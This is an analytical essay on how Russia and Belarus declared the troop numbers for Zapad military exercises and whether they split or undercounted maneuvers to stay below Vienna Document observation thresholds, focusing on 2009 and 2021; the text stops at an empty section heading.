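# Zapad exercise numbers and the splitting of maneuvers below Vienna Document thresholds

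## The Zapad exercises and the Vienna Document's reporting rules

Zapad (Russian for "west") is a large military exercise that Russia and Belarus hold together every four years in Belarus and western Russia. Both countries participate in the Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness among the states of Europe, Central Asia and North America. It requires a state planning a large exercise in Europe to announce it in advance and to invite foreign observers if it involves 13,000 or more troops. The official numbers for the Zapad exercises of 2009, 2013 and 2017 were between 11,900 and 12,700. Western governments say that these exercises and the 2021 exercise were far larger than declared, and that Russia and Belarus presented one operation as several smaller ones to avoid having to invite observers. Russia says that each declaration followed the rules.

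Who is right depends on what counts as one exercise and which troops count toward its size. The same difficulty can arise under any rule that bases duties on the size of an activity and lets the party concerned decide what the activity includes. For example, recent laws on artificial intelligence place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing, and a developer might try to divide the training into parts.

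### Russia's annual strategic exercises

The name Zapad dates from the Soviet era. ICDS (2017), a defense research center in Tallinn, describes the Cold War Zapad exercises as displays of Warsaw Pact might, and considers Zapad-81, held in September 1981, the most impressive. The present series began in 2008, when, according to NATO (2017), Russia resumed regular yearly strategic exercises with Kavkaz-2008 in the North Caucasus. Since then the exercise has rotated on a four-year cycle among the military districts, the regional commands that control the forces in their part of the country: west (Zapad), east (Vostok), center (Tsentr) and south (Kavkaz). In 2016 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, publicly named Zapad-2017 as the next exercise, according to MEMRI (2016), an institute that translates foreign media.

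NATO describes each exercise as a test of whether the chosen district can fight in its own region, whether the other districts can mobilize to support it, and whether the General Staff can direct the whole. The public sees about a week of activity, usually in September. *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting* (Norberg and Simpson, 2021) describes a much longer sequence. Staffs begin preparing in the spring, units assemble as much as four to six weeks before the main week, and afterwards they return to base and commanders review the results. This outline is Norberg's own impression, not a Russian scheme. The length of the sequence affects troop counts because a total for the whole summer will exceed a total for one week.

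The Russian defense ministry publishes a participant count for each exercise. The table gives these counts for three cycles, taken from Norberg and Simpson except for the 2009 count, which is NATO's.

| Exercise | 2009–2012 | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad (west) | 11,900 | 11,920 | 12,700 |
| Vostok (east) | 20,000 | 155,000 | 300,000 |
| Tsentr (center) | 12,000 | 95,000 | 128,000 |
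| Kavkaz (south) | 8,000 | 12,500 | 79,500 |

The numbers for the eastern and central exercises grew more than tenfold, while Zapad's ended within a thousand troops of where it began. Norberg and Simpson, like NATO, explain the difference by the Vienna Document's zone of application, which covers Europe only as far as the Urals. A large number therefore brings Russia obligations in the west but not in the Far East. Most of the Russian armed forces are based west of the Urals in peacetime, and Norberg and Simpson think it unlikely that a strategic exercise there involves only a fraction as many troops as one in the east.

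That argument rests on the purpose of an exercise, not a count of soldiers. Norberg and Simpson themselves caution that the ministry may want to inflate Russia's strength to intimidate, so part of the gap could come from eastern numbers that are too high. Kavkaz-2020, at 79,500, also doesn't fit the pattern.

Zapad worries Russia's neighbors more than the other three because Russia holds it partly in Belarus, an ally that borders Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Ukraine. Belarus and Russia form the Union State, a framework of political and military integration. They have also planned a second joint exercise, Union Shield, between Zapads. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* forecast a Union Shield for 2023, but it did not take place. Alexander Graef, in the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025), describes the usual Zapad scenario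 as an attack on the Union State by foreign countries and irregular forces that want to change its regime. In 2021 the fictional attackers were called Nyaris, Pomorie and the Polar Republic. The defenders held them off, then spent four days retaking lost ground. Daivis Petraitis, a retired Lithuanian major, interprets the series since 1999 as a test of plans for war with a strong opponent in the West.

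Other Russian exercises have preceded or masked military operations. Kavkaz-2008 ended on 2 August 2008. According to NATO, Russian troops stayed on the Georgian border, and on 7 August a force of about 40,000 began operations in Georgia. Russia had announced 8,000 participants for the exercise. NATO quotes a Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, who told a Moscow newspaper at the time that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. In 2014 an exercise called at short notice masked troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis, and Graef adds that major exercises preceded the full-scale invasion of 2022.

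No attack began under cover of a Zapad exercise, though the 2013 and 2021 exercises each came about five months before a Russian attack on Ukraine. Most strategic exercises did not lead to an attack, and Graef points out that they also serve to signal resolve and deter. A neighbor watching tens of thousands of troops assemble cannot know in advance whether the exercise will lead to an attack.

### From Helsinki to the Vienna Document

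That uncertainty is older than Zapad in its present form. During the Cold War, both alliances moved very large forces around Europe for maneuvers, and each feared that the other might turn a maneuver into a surprise attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to give 21 days' notice of maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional. On Soviet territory, the promise covered only maneuvers within 250 kilometers of the European border.

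States kept these promises selectively. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, writes in an article for the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the Helsinki conference) that governments announced 72 large maneuvers between 1975 and 1986, and that observers attended 47 of them under narrow restrictions.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 was much stricter. States now had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and had to invite observers from every participating state if it involved at least 17,000 troops. The area covered expanded to all of Europe up to the Urals. The document also introduced the idea that a single exercise is one conducted under a "single operational command", which is what much of the later dispute is about. The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm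 Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* dates the breakthrough to late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signaled that it would accept inspections on its own territory.

The first Vienna Document followed in 1990 and added a yearly exchange of data on forces and weapons. The participating states lowered the thresholds for observation in 1992, partly because armies were shrinking, and revised the text again in 1994 and 1999. The 1999 version applied to Zapad-2009. The 2011 version, which ended an 11-year deadlock among the participating states according to the OSCE article *Vienna Document 2011*, applied to the exercises of 2013, 2017 and 2021. Graef reports that Russia has stopped implementing the Vienna Document altogether since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

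The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) describes its measures as "politically binding". Governments commit to one another to follow them without signing or ratifying a treaty, and no court can rule on a breach. Other governments can ask for clarification, raise the matter in OSCE meetings, and draw their own conclusions about the state's intentions.

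The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) set legally binding ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft, whereas the Vienna Document was a political commitment that no court could enforce. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, counts both agreements and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights among the key instruments that made European forces predictable. Because the Vienna Document was not a treaty, states could adapt it without lengthy ratification, as an OSCE article of 2010 observes. After Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, states relied more on the Vienna Document. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) makes the same point, citing the loss of information that followed.

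### The thresholds

The 1999 text sets two thresholds for exercises. If an exercise reaches the notification threshold, the state must announce it in writing to all participating states at least 42 days before it starts. If it reaches the observation threshold, the state must also invite observers from all of them.

| What the state counts | Notification threshold | Observation threshold |
|---|---|---|
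| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Guns (artillery, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm and above) | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious landing, helicopter landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The 2011 revision did not change these levels. The Arms Control Association lists the same troop and equipment numbers for the current version, and Norberg and Simpson cite the 2011 text for the four observation levels that apply to an ordinary exercise.

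An exercise needs to reach only one of the thresholds in the table, so a state must announce an exercise with 8,000 troops if 260 tanks take part. Support troops count toward the total, and an exercise is notifiable if it reaches a threshold "at any time during the activity". An exercise with exactly 13,000 troops requires observers, although commentators often write "more than 13,000". The notification and observation thresholds are the same for armored vehicles and guns, so an exercise with 500 armored vehicles requires both notification and observers.

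Other conditions narrow the rule. It applies to land forces, including amphibious and airborne troops. Ships and aircraft matter mainly as additions to a land exercise. The troops must form a division or at least two brigades or regiments and take part in the same exercise activity under a single operational command. A state that calls an exercise without warning its own troops need not give the 42 days' notice.

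In the announcement, the state must give the purpose, dates and area of the exercise, the level of command, the number of troops from each country, the tanks, guns and helicopters involved, and the name of every participating formation and unit down to brigade or regiment. It must also explain how the exercise relates to other notifiable exercises. By 15 November each year, it sends the other states a calendar of the notifiable exercises it expects to hold the following year.

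These thresholds suit Cold War armies better than today's. According to the 2010 OSCE article, modern exercises normally stayed below even the notification threshold, and the dangerous deployments before the 2008 Georgian war had not obliged anyone to invite observers. In 2012 the participating states encouraged voluntary notice of significant exercises below the thresholds. A troop count under 13,000 is therefore not in itself evidence of evasion.

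A declared size below 13,000 troops looks odder for the main yearly exercise of the largest armed forces in Europe. NATO officials told a contributor to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 as smaller than 13,000 troops, and so had never had to host a mandatory observation. One of the contributor's examples, Vostok-2014, is weak evidence because Russia held it in its Eastern Military District, outside the zone of application, and did not have to declare it.

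### What observers may see

Each of the other 55 participating states may send two observers, so the host may receive up to 110. The observers have the same immunities as diplomats, and the host must transport, lodge and feed them. They may watch from when the exercise first reaches the observation threshold until it drops below that threshold for the last time.

At the start, the host briefs observers on the purpose and phases of the exercise and on any changes since the announcement. It gives them a map of the area and the opening positions at a scale of 1:250,000 or finer, and briefs them again at least once a day. Observers may use their own binoculars, cameras, dictaphones and night-vision devices once the host has examined and approved them. They have a right to see combat and support units of every participating division and, whenever possible, to visit smaller units and talk with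 commanders and soldiers. The host should also fly them over the area by helicopter if it can, to give them an impression of the exercise's scale.

The host guides the observers, sets their program and may close off restricted sites. But the declared purpose of the visit is to let observers confirm that the exercise is unthreatening and matches its announcement, and they are well placed to do so. They have a map and a list of units, and they spend days among the troops. They have a fair chance of noticing a brigade that is in the field but not on the list.

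A state avoids this check if its exercise stays below 13,000 troops and below the equipment levels. It must still announce an exercise of 9,000 troops or more, but other states have to take the announcement largely on trust, apart from the few inspections the Vienna Document allows. The official troop numbers for Zapad in 2009, 2013 and 2017 all fall between these two thresholds.

### Limits on very large exercises

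The participating states also accepted limits on the largest exercises. A state may hold only one exercise in three calendar years that involves more than 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armored vehicles or 900 guns. It must inform the other states by 15 November of the second calendar year before the exercise. For an exercise in September 2017, the deadline was 15 November 2015, 22 months ahead. The state must then include the exercise in the annual calendar it sends out the following November. If it misses either step, it may not hold the exercise.

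The limits are looser for smaller exercises. A state may hold up to six exercises a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, and only three of these may exceed 25,000. It may not run more than three exercises above 13,000 troops at the same time.

The 40,000-troop limit is hard to reconcile with the Russian rotation, because Kavkaz comes the year before Zapad and both take place in the zone of application. If each were a single exercise of more than 40,000 troops there, Russia would break the limit in every cycle, however much notice it gave and however many observers it invited. NATO's estimates are 120,000 troops for Kavkaz-2016 and 60,000 to 70,000 for Zapad-2017, though not all of those troops were necessarily in Europe or in one exercise. If enough of them were, an accurate declaration would have required Russia to shrink or cancel one of the two exercises, in addition to hosting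 foreign observers for a week.

### Declared figures, totals and estimates

Much of the dispute over Zapad comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. The declared figure is the number of troops a state reports as falling under the Vienna Document. The announced total is the number a defense ministry gives the public for the whole exercise, which may include sailors, air crews and soldiers thousands of kilometers away. An estimate is a figure calculated by outsiders, and depends on which activities they count.

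Kavkaz-2016 shows how easily different kinds of troop figures can be confused. The Russian ministry stated 12,500 participants. After the exercise, Norberg and Simpson report, it said 120,000 had taken part at various stages across Russia. The larger number covers a wider set of activities, so it does not prove the smaller one false. NATO, however, lists the 120,000 in its column of estimates, which makes an official Russian total look like the finding of outside analysts. Its entry for Kavkaz-2008 has a similar flaw. It lists 40,000 "estimated participating troops", the same number that the article gives for the force that entered Georgia.

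Estimates also differ greatly from one another. Shortly before Zapad-2017, Igor Sutyagin collected several in *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary for RUSI, a London defense institute. The Polish General Staff expected around 100,000 Russian troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000, while Sutyagin himself estimated 65,000 to 70,000. The official number was 12,700. Miscounting alone hardly explains such a wide range, and the estimators very likely differed in what they counted as part of the exercise.

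A state that wants to stay below a threshold can understate the number of troops or change what it counts as a single exercise. Suppose it plans to exercise 60,000 troops under one headquarters. If it announces one exercise with 12,000 troops, it is correctly describing the activity as a single exercise but underreporting its size, and anyone who manages to count the soldiers can prove it.

A state that announces five exercises of 12,000 troops each, with five names and five commanders, is splitting. The numbers are accurate and add up to the real total, but the state does not have to invite observers, and the 40,000-troop limit does not apply. It must still explain in each announcement how that exercise relates to the other four. If it instead holds eight exercises of 7,500 troops each, it does not have to announce any of them, so it avoids that requirement too.

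Counting soldiers does not expose either version. A critic would have to show that the pieces were parts of one exercise, perhaps by pointing to a shared headquarters, a shared scenario or orders that passed between them, and the other side would have to accept that such evidence settles the question.

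## What counts as one exercise: Zapad-2009 and Ladoga-2009

In September 2009 Russia was running two large exercises near its western borders, Zapad in Belarus and western Russia, and Ladoga in Russia's northwest. On the official figures, each was too small to require foreign observers, but the two together were large enough. Whether they counted as one exercise depends on a few lines of the 1999 Vienna Document.

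### The single-command rule

Paragraph 40 of the Vienna Document sets out which exercises a state must announce. It covers ordinary land exercises in which army formations take part "in the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". The thresholds apply to everyone in that activity, including foreign troops. Two brigades training on neighboring ranges under unconnected commanders are therefore in two separate exercises.

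The Vienna Document does not define "exercise activity" or "operational command", so each state has to interpret them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) does this for American commanders. It defines a single activity as a "self-contained" one and has commanders judge each exercise in a series separately. The single operational command is the headquarters with authority to assign missions to the forces in the field, and it need not be in the field itself. A general in Moscow could therefore be the single commander of brigades in Belarus and near St. Petersburg if that general assigned their missions.

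This guidance binds only American forces, but every army has to decide what counts as one exercise. Because all chains of command end with one person, treating any common superior as sufficient would make everything a country's army did in a given week one exercise. If only the immediate commander mattered, a state could split one exercise into two by appointing a second general. The American definition falls between these extremes because it depends on who actually gives the troops their tasks.

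### Where a large operation can be divided

A state that wants to exercise 20,000 troops without inviting observers can put half under one headquarters and half under another. Russia's military districts offer a ready-made boundary, and in 2009 Moscow and Leningrad each had its own district. NATO makes a similar point about later exercises, saying that when Russia gave its Northern Fleet a separate district in December 2014, it created an "administrative divide" between major parts of its exercises facing west. Separate headquarters are not suspicious in themselves, since armies often train one district at a time, but they matter if a higher headquarters is in fact assigning the missions.

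The state can also divide the exercise by date, because only the peak number of troops counts toward a threshold. If 8,000 soldiers exercise for a week and go home before 8,000 others arrive, 16,000 have taken part but the count is 8,000, and the state does not have to announce anything. Outsiders who add up everyone they saw over several weeks may therefore arrive at a number far above the Vienna Document count.

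Giving the parts different names has no legal effect. One activity under one commander is a single exercise even if it has two names, and activities that are otherwise separate remain so even if they share a name. Names still matter in practice because the state holding the exercise writes the notifications, which follow its own names and boundaries. Other governments need their own evidence to argue that those boundaries are wrong.

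An exercise can also be divided along national borders. Under paragraph 39, the host state must announce an exercise on its territory, even if none of its own troops take part. A visiting state must also announce the exercise if its own contingent reaches the notification threshold. According to the Joint Chiefs' guidance, some exercises will therefore need two announcements, one from the United States and one from the host.

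Paragraph 39 refers to a single host and does not cover exercises that span two countries. Each host might have to report the full total, or only the troops on its own soil. If each reports only the troops on its own soil, 20,000 troops split evenly between two countries become two groups of 10,000, and neither country has to invite observers. Russia took that view in 2017, when according to NATO it declined to announce Zapad because only 2,000 troops would exercise on its territory, and it relied on the same rule in 2021. The wording of paragraph 40 fits reporting the full total better, because its thresholds apply to a single activity "in the zone of application", and the zone includes both countries.

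The small parts of a split maneuver are also hard to connect, because an announcement only has to explain how the exercise relates to other notifiable exercises. If a state holds one exercise of 12,000 troops and two of 8,000, other governments receive one announcement, which can leave out the two smaller ones.

### The three exercises of 2009

Russia was open about the overall program. On 5 June 2009 Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the General Staff, announced "a series of large-scale drills", according to *Russia to deploy 2 armies in Belarus for Zapad military drills* (2009), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The series included Zapad, Ladoga and an exercise in the North Caucasus known as Kavkaz-2009.

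| Exercise | Dates | Main forces | Official troop figure | NATO military staff's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2009 | 29 June–6 July | North Caucasus district, Black Sea Fleet, Caspian Flotilla | 8,500 | none given |
| Ladoga-2009 | 10 August–28 September | Leningrad district, some Siberian units, Northern and Baltic Fleets | about 7,000 | 15,000 |
| Zapad-2009 | 8–29 September | Belarusian forces, units from the Moscow and Volga-Urals districts | about 12,500 | 18,000 |

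The Russian defense ministry gave the figure of 12,500 for Zapad at the start of the exercise, according to DefenceTalk's *Russia, Belarus start Zapad 2009 military exercise* (2009). NATO's later table lists 11,900. Both figures lie between the notification and observation thresholds.

Zapad and Ladoga overlapped for three weeks. Russia's official figures for the two add up to about 19,500 troops, well above the observation threshold. By those figures, Russia had to invite observers only if the two were one exercise.

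Kavkaz's 8,500 troops do not add to that sum, because the exercise ended five weeks before Ladoga began and they were never in the field together with the others.

By the official figures, Zapad was also the only one of the three exercises that had to be announced, and the announcement did not have to mention Ladoga or Kavkaz because both involved fewer than 9,000 troops. Belarus gave other governments some information about Zapad at the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation on 9 September, a day after the exercise began, according to *Cablegate* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable from the US Mission to the OSCE.

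Several of the numbers are very close to a limit. Caucasian Knot's *Exercises "Kavkaz-2009" are over in the south of Russia* (2009) lists 8,500 troops, about 200 tanks, 450 armored combat vehicles and "up to 250" guns. The notification thresholds are 9,000, 250, 500 and 250. If Kavkaz had 250 guns, Russia had to announce it and invite observers, because 250 guns is the threshold for both notification and observation. For Zapad, the Atlantic Council's *Russian war games worry Poland* (2009) gives 228 tanks and 470 armored vehicles, again just under the limits. The Russian ministry gave "up to 200" items of equipment for the same exercise, so the two counts evidently cover different things.

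So many figures just below the thresholds suggest that planners had the thresholds in mind. That would not be a breach, because a state may keep an exercise small to avoid observers, just as it may hold no exercise at all. But the figures would look the same if someone had invented them to fit, or had divided a larger exercise into parts that each fell below the thresholds.

Makarov also said that over 60,000 personnel would take part in the exercises he had announced. The official figures for the three exercises add up to only about 28,000, including the Belarusians. The gap is less damning than it looks, because the 60,000 was a forecast made before any of the exercises began, and it may have included sailors from three fleets and people who were never in the field at the same time. It is a total for a summer of training, so it does not show how many land troops were in any one exercise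 on any one day.

### Osen-2009

The claim that Kavkaz, Ladoga and Zapad were one exercise rests mainly on the name "Osen 2009" (Autumn 2009). *Zapad 2009 Rehearses Countering a NATO Attack on Belarus* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2009) reports that in September 2009 Lieutenant-General Sergey Skokov, chief of the main staff of the Russian Ground Forces, described the three as parts of Osen 2009, a set of strategic maneuvers that had started in June. Igor Sutyagin of RUSI later used Osen 2009 as his example of what he calls a standard Russian trick of declaring the episodes of one exercise to be separate exercises.

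Skokov's statement shows that Russia planned the three exercises together, but it is weaker evidence that one headquarters ran them. He spoke of different kinds of threat from the west, east and south, and the exercises differed accordingly. Kavkaz ended with troops surrounding a mock band of terrorists, while in Zapad they repelled a simulated attack on Belarus. Under the Joint Chiefs' guidance, exercises that train for different wars in different months under one heading are a series, and commanders would judge each one separately.

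If Osen was a single exercise, Russia would have had to announce it by 18 May, six weeks before Kavkaz began, and describe each phase. But observers may come only once an exercise reaches the observation threshold. By the official figures, Osen would have reached it in September, when Zapad joined Ladoga, so observers would still have missed all of Kavkaz.

### How closely Zapad and Ladoga were linked

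The case for treating Zapad and Ladoga as one exercise is much stronger. They ran at the same time on adjoining parts of the same front. A Bloomberg report republished by the Atlantic Council (2009) describes Ladoga as war games at nine Russian sites, held in parallel with maneuvers that tested the response to an invasion from Poland and the Baltic states. The Barents Observer's *Large strategic exercise in Russia* (2009) reports that the Northern Fleet took part in Ladoga and that two of its large landing ships also took part in Zapad, at Baltiysk in the Kaliningrad region.

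The publicly named commands were different, however. General Vladimir Boldyrev, the commander of the Ground Forces, led Ladoga, according to an aide quoted in RIA Novosti's *Russia holds large-scale Ladoga-2009 military drills* (2009). One aim of Ladoga was to place army, navy and air force units under a joint command, and Boldyrev watched part of it from the bridge of a destroyer. The Russian and Belarusian General Staffs planned Zapad together. A Russian ministry press release quoted in the Kyiv Post (2009) described the participants as the command bodies and units of the "regional grouping", a combined Belarusian-Russian force.

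One would expect these arrangements if the exercises were separate, but they are also compatible with a single command one level up. Makarov had taken direct command of Kavkaz that summer, which Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Armed Forces Develop an “Information Pipeline”* (2009) calls unprecedented for a chief of the General Staff. So he might also have assigned missions in both September exercises, but nothing in these reports shows that he did.

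### The dispute at NATO

The ambassadors of NATO's member states discussed the exercises at a North Atlantic Council meeting on 18 November 2009. *Cablegate* (2009), a leaked secret cable from the US Mission to NATO dated 23 November, gives an American account of the meeting. NATO regularly refuses to comment on whether the leaked cables are accurate, according to The Moscow Times' *Leaks See NATO Not Impressed by Military*.

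In a briefing to the ambassadors, NATO's International Military Staff counted 18,000 troops in Zapad (11,000 Russian and 7,000 Belarusian) and 15,000 Russian troops in Ladoga. It assessed that the two exercises had shared a command center, and said that Russia had carried out the scenario as a series of exercises, "possibly" to keep troop numbers below the level that requires observers.

These findings don't fit together easily. If the staff's numbers are right and count the troops that the Vienna Document counts, Zapad and Ladoga each exceeded 13,000 troops on their own, so splitting them would not have been enough to avoid observers. The hosts would also have had to understate the numbers, and the main charge would then be underreporting rather than splitting. At 11,000 troops, the Russian contingent in Zapad would also have been large enough to require a separate announcement from Russia,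 but at the official figure of 6,000 it was not.

The staff may instead have counted people whom the rule leaves out. Ladoga lasted seven weeks, and a total for the whole period could be much higher than the peak. RIA Novosti's list of participants includes interior troops, border guards and two fleets along with the army. The American guidance also excludes troops who take part from their permanent bases without going into the field. The cable does not explain how the staff reached its totals, so the totals do not establish whether either exercise exceeded the threshold, or by how much.

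Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador, told allies at a closed council meeting that "a case could be made" that Russia had breached the Vienna Document, because Moscow had not let observers in. German experts, however, had determined that Russia had not formally violated it.

According to the same cable, Germany was "tough on Russia" and said that the exercises' scope and purpose did not match the relationship NATO wanted. Its finding that no formal breach had occurred therefore deserves more weight than the same finding from Moscow. The cable gives no reasons for the finding, though, and the German experts may have relied on the official numbers, the separate commands, or both.

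Germany also reminded the other allies that NATO had opposed lowering the threshold for observers. If so, the alliance was complaining about a gap it had helped to keep open. In 2006 the OSCE states agreed that each could voluntarily announce its largest exercise below the thresholds, but under the Joint Chiefs' guidance the United States will not do this for any of its exercises. These positions don't make a divided exercise lawful, but they do make it harder to argue that any large exercise without observers violates a shared understanding of openness.

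NATO sounded more certain in public. The day after the council meeting, its spokesman James Appathurai said that all 28 members were displeased about the lack of observers and that the alliance considered it a violation, according to Charter 97's *NATO* (2009), a report on a Belarusian opposition news site. If the report is accurate, he attributed to the whole alliance a view that Germany had disputed the day before.

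Russia responded on 25 November in the NATO-Russia Council. A second cable from the US Mission to NATO, dated 10 December, describes a bad-tempered meeting. Dmitri Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, said that the exercises were defensive and that Russia had been transparent by inviting international observers when it had no legal duty to. Belarus had invited observers from four neighboring countries, whereas the Vienna Document requires an invitation to every participating state for exercises above the threshold. This difference may explain why one side spoke of invited observers and the other of their absence.

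Rogozin's legal claim holds only if Zapad and Ladoga were separate exercises and the official numbers were right. The cable records no argument from him on either point, and according to the Americans his briefing contained no substantive information about the exercises. He instead discussed other countries' maneuvers, saying that Ukraine would hold eight exercises in 2010 with more than 7,000 troops each. Having added up Ukraine's exercises to show how much it was training, Rogozin had no obvious reason to object to NATO counting Zapad and Ladoga together. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary general, closed the meeting by saying that the scale and scenario of the Russian exercises did not correspond to the spirit of the council. In the American account, he did not accuse Russia of breaking the Vienna Document.

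### NATO's two numbers for Zapad-2009

NATO's 2017 table of Russian exercises lists an estimated 13,000 troops for Zapad-2009. That is 5,000 fewer than NATO's military staff counted in 2009, and only 1,100 more than the official figure printed beside it. Appathurai had already cited approximately 13,000 Russian and Belarusian troops in November 2009, so both that figure and the military staff's higher one were in use at NATO headquarters in the same month.

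The table has no explanation of its method. NATO may have revised the count, or used the number it had already made public because the other was secret. The two numbers may also cover different areas or different kinds of troops. The estimate for Zapad-2013 in the same column is 90,000, and a jump that large suggests that the estimates do not all measure the same thing.

NATO's figures therefore don't establish that Zapad-2009 alone was well above the observation threshold, but they don't confirm the official figure either. An estimate of 13,000 is exactly at the threshold, so a difference of a few hundred soldiers could determine whether observers were required, and rounding can hide a difference that small. The Barents Observer, for instance, reported 5,000 to 6,000 Russian and 7,000 to 8,000 Belarusian troops, a total of 12,000 to 14,000. Since Ladoga does not appear in the table, the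 lower estimate doesn't help determine whether the two exercises were one. If they were, the official numbers were already high enough to require observers.

### What would show a single command

The best evidence would be orders from one headquarters assigning missions to units in both Zapad and Ladoga during the weeks when they overlapped. Such orders would show that the two exercises had a single operational command in the American sense. An order moving a brigade from one exercise to the other in response to events would be especially strong evidence. Intercepted messages, planning documents or the accounts of officers who took part could supply such evidence, but the two cables from the US Mission to NATO contain none.

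NATO's military staff believed it had found a shared headquarters, which is the next best evidence that Zapad-2009 and Ladoga-2009 were a single exercise. But two staffs can work in the same building, and a national command center may follow every exercise in the country without directing any of them. The finding would be stronger if NATO had said whether the center gave orders or only received reports.

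Evidence that one directing staff ran both exercises would also help. These officers run an exercise from outside, deciding when the imaginary enemy attacks and whether a counterattack succeeds. With a shared staff, a defeat near St. Petersburg could have changed what the troops in Belarus had to do next. That would suggest that Zapad and Ladoga were one activity, but proving it would also require evidence that one headquarters commanded the troops.

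If two exercises share only a fictional enemy, their common scenario is weak evidence that they were one exercise, because armies reuse scenarios. It is stronger evidence if the second exercise started from the outcome of the first.

Other governments should get some of this information without spying. In its annual calendar, each state must designate the "direct operational command" of every notifiable exercise. The later announcement has to give only the level of command, and the Joint Chiefs tell American officers to enter a generic term such as "division" or "corps". If the calendar had listed both Zapad and Ladoga, other governments could have checked whether the same headquarters appeared twice, but Ladoga's official strength of 7,000 was too low to require an entry.

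## Which troops count: the official figures for Zapad-2021

Even when states agree on where an exercise begins and ends, they must still decide which troops to count. For Zapad-2021, the Russian defense ministry announced about 200,000 participants but said that no more than 6,400 troops on Russian soil came under the Vienna Document. Both figures can be correct only if the document's rules exclude nearly all of the 200,000.

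### Who counts toward a threshold

The exercise thresholds apply to "formations of land forces". Two footnotes in the 2011 text, published by the OSCE, extend that term to amphibious, airmobile or heliborne, and airborne forces. The 1999 text, available from the online European integration archive CVCE (2005), has the same footnotes with different numbers. Russia's paratroopers form a separate branch of its armed forces and its marines belong to the navy, so without the footnotes a Russian official could leave both out of a count of land forces.

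The paragraph on observation doesn't repeat the notification rule's words "including support troops", but it covers the same activities, so the same people presumably count toward both thresholds.

Ships' crews and air force personnel do not count toward the troop total. A state must describe their role in a notifiable exercise, but for the air force only if it expects 200 or more sorties by aircraft other than helicopters. The Arms Control Association notes that amphibious landings are an exception, because their thresholds cover all troops who land from the sea.

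Troops count only if they exercise inside the zone of application. A regiment training in Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast, adds nothing to the total even if its exercise has the same name and commander as one near Poland. A unit's home base doesn't matter, so if Russia moves a Siberian brigade to a range in European Russia, its soldiers count once they join the exercise there.

Under the Vienna Document, only troops in the field count, and only the largest number present at any one time matters. The text is less clear about armed bodies outside the regular forces, such as Russia's National Guard, an internal security force. The footnotes on land forces don't mention them.

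### Five official figures

Zapad-2021 ran from 10 to 16 September 2021. Wilk and Żochowski (2021), in *The Zapad-2021 exercises. Russian strategy in practice*, a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, note that the Russian ministry first announced a figure above 13,000 participants for a Zapad exercise that year. It did so on 20 August at a briefing for foreign military attachés, where it also gave the figure of 6,400. By mid-October there were five official figures.

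| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 200,000 | Russia | All participants in Russia and Belarus |
| 12,800 | Belarus | Troops in Belarus |
| About 7,500 | Russia in its formal notification, according to the United States | Troops in Zapad-2021 |
| 6,400 at most | Russia | Russian troops on Russian soil under the Vienna Document |
| 9,000 at most | Russia, after the exercise | Russian and foreign troops in the "Russian phase" |

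The Belarusian figure is 200 below the observation threshold. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Massive Zapad 2021 War Games Begin* (2021) breaks it down into some 10,300 Belarusians, 2,500 Russians and 50 Kazakhs. Belarusian state television rounded it to "almost 13,000" in *Exercise "Zapad-2021" to be held on September 10-16 in Belarus* (tvr.by, 2021).

The declared total was so close to the threshold that a small undercount would be enough to avoid inviting observers. In *Zapad-2021* (War on the Rocks, 2021), Michael Kofman of the Center for Naval Analyses calls the Belarusian numbers "clearly untrue" because more than 2,500 Russians already seemed to be in the country. His own estimate of 2,500 to 3,500 Russians on Belarusian ranges before the exercise is less decisive. The lower end matches the declaration, while the upper end would raise the total to 13,800. Some of the Russians may also have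 been air force or air defense crews, who don't count toward the threshold.

If Zapad-2021 was one exercise, the official figures reach the threshold for inviting observers without any such correction. The 6,400 Russian troops in Russia and the 12,800 troops in Belarus add up to 19,200. Critics can therefore argue that Russia and Belarus should have invited observers without relying on the 200,000 figure, but they must show that the troops on both sides of the border belonged to the same exercise under a single operational command.

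The equipment figures are also close to the limits. Observers are mandatory from 300 tanks or 250 guns. Gavrilov (2021), who headed the Russian delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, gave 290 tanks and 240 guns for the exercise in both countries in *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise*, a statement to the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation. Wilk and Żochowski read these numbers as covering Russia alone and list a further 140 tanks and 110 guns for Belarus, which would bring the totals to 430 tanks and 350 guns, well above both limits. Gavrilov introduced his numbers with the words "all told", which favors the lower totals.

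The tanks may also explain why Russia sent a notification. Both troop figures, 6,400 and 7,500, are below the notification threshold of 9,000, but 290 tanks exceeds the threshold of 250. But if 140 of those tanks were in Belarus, Russia's own part of the exercise had only 150 and did not require notification. Russia would then have been either giving notice voluntarily or treating the tanks in both countries as part of one exercise.

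### The exchange at the OSCE

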